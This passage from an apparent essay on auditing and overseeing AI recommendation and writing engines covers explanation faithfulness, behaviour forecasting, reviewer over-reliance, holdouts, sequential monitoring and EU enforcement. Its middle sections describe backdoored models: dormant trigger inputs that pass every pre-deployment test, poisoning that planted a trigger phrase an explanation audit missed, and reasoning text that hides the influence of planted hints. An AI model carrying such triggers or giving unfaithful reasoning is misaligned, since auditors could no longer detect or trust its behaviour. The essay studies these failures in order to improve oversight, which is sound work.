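An explanation can also differ from the computation it is supposed to describe. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) cites several studies in which hints planted in a question changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, so an auditor who relied on that text would miss the hints' influence. In other studies, researchers changed the reasoning and the model often gave the same answer.

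Researchers also don't agree on what makes an explanation successful. They can measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds embeddings, whether people find its units readable, or whether changing a unit has the expected effect. An autoencoder could do well on all three measures and still have no unit for the pattern an auditor needed to find. Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the system will do. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes such a test for records of AI agents' decisions, in which a second reader must be able to predict from the record what the agent would do if something changed. Engines A and B show why this test is useful, because their Shapley values are correct by definition but would fail it.

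### A theorem about identical scores

Inspection might be necessary even if it often fails. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that it is and offer a proof. They define a prediction-side certificate as any measure that depends only on the inputs, correct answers and predictions in the test cases. Examples include accuracy and how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to their theorem, two models can score the same on every such measure even though one is sound and the other will fail after deployment.

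The proof gives one model a dormant input. Suppose an engine approves an article if its score s(x) is above zero. A compromised copy uses the score

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

where v(x) is 1 if the article contains a certain rare phrase and 0 otherwise, and W is a large number. If no test article contains the phrase, v is always 0, so s′(x) = s(x) for every article in the test. No statistic calculated from the results can distinguish the two. Once the phrase appears, the copy approves articles that the original would reject. A person who could read the weights would see that W is large in one model and zero in the other. When Shakhovska and colleagues built such a pair, the compromised model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 as they activated the dormant input, although the two had been identical in testing.

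This is close to Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue", which also agree on every case examined so far, but adds a precise account of what further information would help. The theorem also holds approximately when the input is rare in testing rather than absent, because the two models' scores then differ only slightly.

The result shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are among engines in use. It covers only tests run before deployment, not monitoring that later encounters the phrase. An auditor could in principle also find the phrase without opening the model, by trying inputs that the original test left out. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so she is unlikely to guess the right one without a clue. Finally, Shakhovska and colleagues measure an explanation by how far it departs from a reference, which requires a version of the model that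 somebody already has reason to trust.

They also tested the idea on real data by training a model to predict which of 30,066 messages from Telegram channels people would forward widely. They then simulated an attack by adding a rare cue to some of the popular messages in the training data, and the model learned the cue as a shortcut. When they added the cue to other messages, the model classified up to 88 percent of them as popular, compared with 28 percent before the attack. Its accuracy on validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because the cue made the task easier, so an editor watching only the scores would have thought the model was improving.

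The inputs the model relied on did change. On the researchers' measure, the distance between its pattern of attributions and the reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and the rise was correlated with the attack's success. But elsewhere in the study the researchers accept distances of up to 0.20, so the model would also have passed the inspection, though someone plotting the measure over time might have noticed the rise.

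A second experiment exposed a more serious weakness. The researchers planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, and once they had poisoned enough of the training data, the phrase worked in nearly every case. The usual scores barely changed. The explanation audit also missed the trigger, because it examined the model's behaviour only on ordinary messages that did not contain the phrase. In the simpler model, every short sequence of letters had its own weight, so an auditor could look up the cue even if it was absent from the messages she examined, but a language model has no such list.

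The theorem therefore shows that ruling out this kind of fault before deployment requires access to the model, at least if the tests contain no example of it, but the experiment shows that access is not enough. Inspection added some information in less hostile conditions. When Shakhovska and colleagues predicted how often a model would make mistakes on Reddit posts about climate, measures of the model's predictions explained 57 percent of the variation in errors. Adding the measure of its explanations raised this to 67 percent.

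### Forecasting behaviour without explaining it

If people want explanations mainly to predict what a system will do, they could try to predict it directly. Levy and colleagues propose training a second model to do this. It reads one question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then forecasts how the first model would behave in related cases, without having to explain the forecast.

The researchers trained forecasters on two tasks. The first was to predict whether the model would give the same answer if run again. To create the training data, they ran the model ten times on each question. If seven runs answer "true", each of those seven gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the other nine runs agree. The second task was to predict how much an answer depends on each part of the question. If the model answers "true" in all ten runs, but in only four after the researchers remove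 a sentence, that sentence gets a label of 0.6.

The forecaster starts as a copy of the model it will predict and is then trained to match these labels. Levy and colleagues compared it with two much larger language models that read the same reasoning but had no special training. The table shows how well each ranked the cases for Qwen3.5-2B, a small model. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

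| Forecaster | Effect of removing part of the question | Same answer on another run |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The model's written reasoning contains information about its future behaviour that even a capable reader misses. The trained forecaster used less than one ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power.

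But people would have to trust the forecaster on its own track record, which brings back the problem of reference classes. When Levy and colleagues trained one on two sets of questions about a different model and tested it on a third set, its forecasts about repeated answers were sometimes almost worthless, with a correlation of 0.005 on one set of logic puzzles. The correlation rose to 0.44 after brief training on puzzles of that kind, which is encouraging if the new subject is known in advance. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown how well the method works on substantially different tasks.

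Like the ordinary scores, a forecaster would probably miss a dormant trigger. Its labels come from running the model on questions somebody chose, and if none of them contains the trigger, the forecaster has no example to learn from.

The experiments used models that reason in text, not recommendation engines. For an engine that only ranks articles, a forecaster may add little, since rerunning the engine with one input changed usually takes little compute. A forecaster could be more useful for an engine that writes. A newspaper could have it flag drafts whose main claim the engine would probably not repeat on a second run, and send those to an editor first. But an engine can repeat the same mistake every time, so the editor would still need to check a random sample of the other drafts.

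## Readers and reviewers as a check

An editor who reviews an engine's drafts protects readers only if she notices the bad ones. A good track record can make her less likely to notice them, because it gives her a reason to stop checking. Researchers have studied this mostly by showing people predictions from a system of known accuracy and recording when people follow them.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

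Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

| | The person follows the engine | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The engine is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| The engine is wrong | Over-reliance | A caught error |

A person can trust an engine by the right amount overall and still follow it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Suppose an engine judges whether 1,000 items are fit to publish and is right about 900. An editor knows this rate but not which judgements are wrong, so she follows the engine on 900 items picked at random and rejects its judgement on the other 100. On average she follows 810 right judgements and 90 wrong ones, and rejects 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones. She therefore judges 820 items correctly, compared with 900 if she had always followed the engine.

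*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its baseline whichever works better, always following the AI or always following the human. Reviewers often fall short of this baseline. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from tasks where the AI was better than the people.

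*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little.

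### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

People may give up on a machine too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

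The model was the better choice, since people's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the experiments with students and 90 to 97 percent more in a task about air passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four experiments that made the comparison, this was true even of participants who had watched it beat the human forecaster. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

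Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw it perform. People may therefore trust an engine too much when it is new and too little once they have seen it make a few mistakes. Trust also depends on what is being recommended. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation engines when choosing books, films and jokes.

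Dietvorst and colleagues also made people choose between the model's forecasts and their own for every forecast in the main task, whereas an editor can usually change a draft. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Allowing changes is an easy way to reduce under-reliance, though the changes may not improve the forecasts.

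### Stated and observed accuracy

A company can also tell people how accurate its engine is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports randomised experiments in which people made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how often people switched to the model's answer and by asking them how much they trusted the model. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what people observed.

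Later studies support the importance of both stated and observed accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also showed people how confident the model was in each prediction. This confidence generally had less influence than the accuracy figures on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen it perform.

People can misread a system's accuracy figures. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted the machine more when told it was right 50 percent of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50 percent is no better than chance. Rephrasing the figure as a frequency, such as five cases in ten, removed almost all of this effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He,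 Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily help them decide when to rely on it.

Whether people would notice an engine getting worse depends partly on how much worse it gets. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 97, 76 and 3 percent, and people trusted the more accurate ones more. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) studied systems whose accuracy changed during use, and did not detect a significant effect of rising or falling accuracy on trust. Participants who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less, whether or not it improved. A publisher that waits for readers to lose trust may therefore learn about a collapse in accuracy, but could easily miss a slow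 decline.

### Explanations and large mistakes

If people could see how a model reached its prediction, they might spot its errors more easily. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

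In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at following them when they were right. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for them were much too high. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

The likely cause was information overload. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note when an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. This suggests that showing an engine's workings to someone who reviews hundreds of items a day may distract her from the items. It does not refute the case for readable models, because the researchers who found the asthma rule in a pneumonia model were examining the model itself and had time to do so.

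An explanation may also persuade people whether or not it is true. *Effects of Explanations of Recommendation Engines* (Reeder, 2020), a master's thesis, included deliberately false explanations alongside simple, technical and visual ones. Any test of explanations needs false ones for comparison. If they raise trust as much as true ones, explanations will increase over-reliance as readily as correct reliance.

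### Rare errors and falling attention

When an engine seldom errs, even an attentive reviewer catches few errors. Suppose she reads 1,000 outputs, two of which contain errors, and catches one. If each output takes a minute to read, she spends nearly 17 hours to stop one error. If she also objects to 1 percent of the sound outputs, she makes about ten mistaken objections for each justified one, and her colleagues may start to take her objections less seriously. If she stopped reading, the share of published outputs without errors would fall from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, and probably nobody would notice.

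Seventeen hours is worthwhile if the error is a libel but not if it is a dull headline. But people's attention seems to depend on how often they find something as well as on what is at stake. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did.

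If a reviewer pays less attention as an engine improves, her lapses can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose an engine makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 90 percent of them, so two reach readers. A new version makes only two errors, but she now catches half, so one reaches readers. The engine makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the number reaching readers has only halved. If she caught none, readers would see as many errors as they did with the old version.

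Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
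| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten cases without an error are weak grounds for deferring to a system. But every radiologist saw those ten cases, so the experiment does not show how much of the deference they caused. The system's error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the effect in a hospital could be quite different in size.

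Reviewers can also rely too much on an engine when it flags nothing. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers worked with and without AI prompts that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. An editor whose software flags doubtful drafts might likewise read the unflagged ones less carefully than she would without it.

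### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Working with AI might also affect how well people do without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors began using it.

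The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

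The fall of six percentage points has a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. These patients may have differed from earlier ones, though the fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

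Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits, for instance by searching less thoroughly. The doctors also showed no drop in finding advanced adenomas, with 0.062 per examination before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards, though these were too rare for the comparison to be conclusive.

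A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection among doctors who had used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent during and 36.3 percent after. Neither group's rate after using AI was significantly different from its rate before.

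The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest change, because some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase and because gains from two years of ordinary practice might have hidden a loss.

If a publisher's reviewers had lost their skill, they would need practice before they could take over from a failed engine. If they had only stopped paying attention, they might recover as soon as they knew the engine was off. In either case, they wouldn't be much use as a check while it was running.

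### A human standard that moves

The Polish results also raise a problem for the track record itself. The second premise of the argument from the record compares an engine with people, and using the engine may have changed those people. In the table above, examinations with AI did 2.9 percentage points better than those without it over the same months. They did 3.1 points worse than examinations before the AI arrived, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison groups had already become used to it.

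Suppose a newspaper's editors judge 90 percent of items correctly before it adopts an engine that judges 88 percent correctly. Two years later, the engine is still at 88 percent, but the editors, who now mostly approve its work, have fallen to 85 percent. A new comparison would show the engine ahead and might persuade the newspaper to give it more authority, even though the engine had not improved.

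The newspaper could avoid this by scoring its editors before introducing the engine and keeping the items for later tests. Those tests would need the same or very similar items, because a plain comparison between years has the weaknesses of the Polish study. The newspaper could also keep a few editors away from the engine. In a published letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. They consider some loss of practice acceptable, since doctors may focus on other parts of the task, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or gives misleading results.

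### Labels on machine-made content

Readers usually have no track record to consult, so publishers often propose to label machine-made content and let readers judge. In two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) added the label "AI-generated" to news headlines. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI wrote them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

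Labels may have even less effect on persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some that an AI expert had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or on how accurate people thought the message was. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert.

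A label that lowers trust in everything also does little to help readers find errors. Suppose an engine produces 1,000 statements, 950 of them true, and a label makes readers reject an extra 4 percent of both the true and the false ones. They reject 38 more true statements and two more false ones. A label is a poor substitute for checking the statements, but it can still be worth having because it shows who is responsible. One might have prevented the calls to sack the Guardian's reporter over Microsoft's automated poll.

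### Measures that improve checking

Several measures make people better at catching errors, though most of them take time. One is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the engine's output. In the third of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, participants estimated each price before and after seeing the model. Those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments, though a comparison between separate experiments is weaker evidence than a randomised one. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested similar measures on 199 people, such as making them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

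The added time is greater for text. An editor who researches each note herself before reading the engine's version might need ten minutes per note instead of one, or about 167 hours for 1,000 notes. She could reasonably do this for a random sample, or for subjects where a mistake would be serious.

Showing uncertainty takes less time. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Such warnings help only if they appear on the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the engine marks 50 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and one of the two errors is among them. An editor who starts with those 50 can find that error within an hour, but the other is among the 950 unmarked outputs, where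 she has less reason to look.

It also helps if people can check a suggestion quickly. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two-reader method, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in such tasks because a doctor can inspect the marked area, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to prefer engines that link each claim to its supporting passage, so that an editor can compare the two in seconds.

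General training may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Planted errors address the decline in attention more directly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays, then alerts the screener that they were not real. If a newspaper adds 20 false notes to the 1,000 in the earlier example, the reviewer meets 22 errors instead of two, which gives her more reason to keep looking. The newspaper also learns how well she is doing. If she catches 15 of the 20, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 51 and 91 percent. Catching one of the two real errors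 would have been compatible with any rate from 1 to 99 percent.

At a minute each, the 20 extra notes add only 2 percent to her reading time. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that, in laboratory searches, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But people who expect more errors also tend to raise more false alarms. The planted notes must resemble the engine's real mistakes, because an editor who learns that they always contain a wrong date will only get better at finding wrong dates. The software must also remove every planted note before publication, including any she approves.

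## The tests, audits and powers of withdrawal that authority requires

An engine's track record can mislead in several ways, and no single check catches them all. For example, planting errors helps a newspaper keep its reviewer alert, but it can't show that an engine is getting credit for clicks readers would have made anyway.

| How a record can mislead | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The engine gets credit for what readers would have done anyway, or changes what they want | A permanent random holdout |
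| The operator reports the best result or leaves out failures | A score kept by someone else |
| The engine behaves better when it recognises a test | Random samples of published output |
| A good average hides a rare disaster | A separate count of severe failures |
| The record belongs to an earlier version | Requalification after each update |
| The record comes from other subjects or languages | Stated limits |
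| The people harmed are not the people who give ratings | A route for complaints |
| The engine gets worse after it has passed | Continuous monitoring and fast withdrawal |

### How each check works

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of readers who never see the engine's suggestions, though they might see the editors' choices instead. Because the group is random, a lasting difference between these readers and the rest is probably due to the engine. Many companies run a holdout before a launch and then end it. A permanent one also reveals effects that build up over months and gives editors a reason to keep choosing articles themselves.

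Suppose a site has 200,000 readers, about 60 percent of whom return the following week. If 5 percent of them are in the holdout, the site can measure the engine's effect on the return rate to within about one percentage point. With 1 percent in the holdout, the margin is 2.2 points. The site should assign people rather than visits to the holdout, since an engine can change what a reader wants next month. The engine can still affect readers in the holdout indirectly. If it makes articles about celebrities popular, the writers may produce more of them, and readers in the holdout will see those too.

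Someone other than the engine's operator should measure its accuracy. On Community Notes, X's own writer can protect its hit rate by deleting a failing note before the note receives a verdict. An outside scorer would draw a random sample from a log of everything the engine produced, including withdrawn items, and mark it by criteria she had set beforehand. A second person should mark some of the same items. If the two disagree about one item in ten, a fall in the measured error rate from 3 to 2 percent may only reflect who did the marking.

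The site needs a separate list of severe failures, drawn up in advance, which might include libel, dangerous medical advice and jokes beside a report of a death. Good suggestions elsewhere can't offset these failures. By the rule of three, a clean record puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of such failures, so it helps to count near misses too. If editors stop nine in ten libellous drafts, ten stopped drafts suggest that about one more has reached readers, even if nobody has complained.

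After an update, the old and new versions can draft suggestions for the same 3,000 articles while only the old one publishes. Suppose both are right or both are wrong on 2,900 articles, which therefore don't help to choose between them. If the new version is right on 65 of the other 100 and the old one on 35, the new one is very probably better, since two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time. But the new version's count of severe failures still has to start from zero. The site can't repeat this test every day for an engine that retrains every night, so it could freeze each version for a month. If a supplier provides the engine, the contract should forbid updates without notice.

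The stated limits list the subjects and languages in which the engine has passed its tests. Everything else goes to an editor, as the notes on medicines do in the earlier example. The software that sorts articles by subject will misfile some of them, so the scorer also needs to check a sample of the software's decisions.

A route for complaints matters most to people outside the audience, such as a restaurant owner whose business an engine wrongly labels unhygienic. She needs a complaint link beside the item and a person who answers within a fixed time. Mukundan and colleagues would require that this person be able to examine the evidence, disregard an output it does not support and correct the result. If the fault is systematic, they would also have the institution reconsider similar cases in which nobody complained.

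Finally, the editor on duty should be able to switch the engine off without permission from the team that built it. The site also needs a replacement for the recommendations, such as a list its editors choose each morning, and it should test the switch regularly. Nobody can recall an email once it is sent, so an engine that writes newsletters needs stricter limits than one that fills a box on a web page.

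### Monitoring without repeated false alarms

A site that checks its engine every day risks mistaking bad luck for a fault. A standard statistical test, run once, gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the analyst repeats it as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent after five equally spaced tests and 25 percent after 20, and it approaches certainty if she never stops.

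Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, remain valid when results are checked repeatedly. Suppose a site tolerates errors in 2 percent of suggestions and wants to withdraw an engine whose error rate has reached 6 percent. It starts with a score of 1 and checks randomly chosen suggestions. It multiplies the score by 3 (0.06/0.02) after each error and by about 0.959 (0.94/0.98) after each sound suggestion. It withdraws the engine if the score reaches 20.

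If only the 5th, 12th and 20th suggestions checked are wrong, the score after 20 checks is 3³ × 0.959¹⁷, or about 13, and the engine remains in use. If the next suggestion is also wrong, the score rises to about 40 and the engine is withdrawn.

When the true error rate is 2 percent, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 cannot have more than one chance in 20 of ever reaching £20, because her average winnings would then exceed her stake. The rule therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever withdrawing an engine with an acceptable error rate, however often anyone looks.

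A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but leaves a bad engine running longer. In the table, the site checks one published suggestion in ten.

| Withdraw when the score reaches | Chance of ever withdrawing an acceptable engine | Average checks before withdrawing one with 6% errors | Errors published by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 20% | 75 | 45 |
| 20 | At most 5% | 125 | 75 |
| 100 | At most 1% | 185 | 110 |
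| 1,000 | At most 0.1% | 275 | 165 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. A low threshold is sensible if the editors' own list is nearly as good as the engine's, because withdrawing the engine too early then does little harm. If the list is much worse, readers get worse recommendations every day the engine is off. The rule is also slow to detect a small decline. At a threshold of 20, an engine with 4 percent errors would typically stay in use for more than 800 checks.

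Another weakness of the rule in long use is that the score sinks almost to zero during a good year, so after a faulty update it would have to climb all the way back before raising an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, which amounts to never letting the score fall below 1. This makes a false alarm certain eventually, but a high threshold keeps false alarms rare. With a threshold of 1,000, an engine with an error rate of exactly 2 percent would cause a false alarm about once every 80,000 checks.

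### A worked design for a news site

Suppose the site with 200,000 readers has an engine that drafts 200 suggestions a day to appear beside its writers' articles. Each suggestion is a link to another article with a one-sentence description. An editor must now approve each one before it is published. The site is considering giving the engine the next level of authority, which would let it publish each suggestion unless an editor vetoes it within half an hour.

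The trial lasts a month. Half the readers see the engine's suggestions and half see suggestions the editors chose. The editor removes severe failures but otherwise leaves the engine's drafts alone, because if she improved them, the results would partly measure her own work. The site asks readers whether the suggestions were worth their time, because counting clicks would also reward clickbait. About 60 percent normally say yes. The site will accept an engine that scores up to 3 percentage points lower than the editors, because promoting the engine would free them for other work.

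The number of answers it needs from each group is

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d² = 7.85 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.03² ≈ 4,200

where p is the usual share of favourable answers and d is the acceptable shortfall. The factor 7.85 gives an engine that is really 3 points worse a 2.5 percent chance of passing, and one that is as good as the editors an 80 percent chance. If one reader in 20 answers, the site must ask about 84,000 people in each group. Halving the acceptable shortfall would quadruple these numbers, and the site doesn't have enough readers for that.

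An outside scorer marks a random 3,000 of the month's 6,000 drafts, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. The engine is given more authority only if it meets every condition.

| Condition for moving up | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Readers value its suggestions about as much as the editors' | The 95% interval rules out a shortfall of 3 points or more |
| Ordinary errors are rare | At most 40 in the 3,000 drafts |
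| Severe failures are very rare | None in the same 3,000 |
| The veto works | Editors catch at least 15 of 20 planted errors in time |
| Its limits are clear | Deaths, crime, elections and medicine stay with an editor |

An engine that makes errors in 1 percent of its drafts would meet the second condition about 97 times in 100, while one that makes errors in 2 percent would meet it less than once in 100. The evidence on severe failures is much weaker. By the rule of three, 3,000 drafts without a severe failure are compatible with a rate as high as one in 1,000, which at 200 suggestions a day is one severe failure every five days. To show a rate of at most one a year, the scorer would have to check 219,000 drafts and find no severe failures, which would take more than 7,000 hours. The site therefore has no good case for letting the engine publish freely, and the veto rung is acceptable only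 because of the veto and the excluded subjects.

After the engine is promoted, 5 percent of readers stay in a holdout group that doesn't receive its suggestions, and the scorer checks 50 published suggestions a day. Any one of several events reduces the engine's authority.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe failure | Switch the engine off at once, until someone finds the cause |
| The monitoring score, never allowed below 1, reaches 1,000 | Return to approval |
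| A new version | Return to approval until it passes the same tests |
| Over a quarter, the weekly return rate is at least 2 points higher in the holdout | Return to approval |
| Nobody has checked a sample for two days | Return to approval |

If the engine's error rate jumps to 6 percent, the monitoring rule will take about 275 checks, or five and a half days, to detect it. By then the site will have published about 66 errors, compared with 22 at the tolerated rate. False alarms would occur about once every four years. The last trigger matters because the record will show no new errors if the scorer is away, just as it would if the engine were working well.

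Promoting an engine takes a month, but demoting it takes minutes. This is reasonable because a mistaken demotion means a few weeks of extra approvals for the editors, whereas leaving a bad engine in place harms readers and the people it writes about.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

European Union law requires large platforms to carry out some of these checks, though few in this form. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

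| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of the recommendation engine, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year, such as harm to minors or to public debate, and reduce them | Very large platforms |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Very large platforms |
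| 38 | Offer a feed that does not use profiling | Very large platforms |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data | Very large platforms |

The platform rules concern material that users supply, so a newspaper that recommends only its own articles is largely outside them.

People who use a feed without profiling resemble a holdout group, except that they chose the feed themselves. They may be unusually worried about privacy or tired of the ordinary feed, so comparing them with other users would not show the engine's effect. A platform could measure that effect by giving a random group the unprofiled feed by default.

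The duty to assess risks also leaves companies much latitude. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that methods for assessing systemic risks under the Act are missing. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which reviewed the reports of eight platforms, found that each company followed its own approach. Companies can also leave products out of their assessments. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed its chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images.

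In May 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Temu had therefore used the wrong reference class. A high percentage of the chargers bought in test purchases failed basic safety tests, which suggested that the risk was real.

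### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined X, TikTok or Meta over how their engines rank posts. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for the misleading blue checkmark, the poor archive of advertisements and the restrictions on researchers' access to public data, according to Fabbri (2026) in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating Grok and X's recommendation engine, and on 3 December Vergnolle described that inquiry as still undecided.

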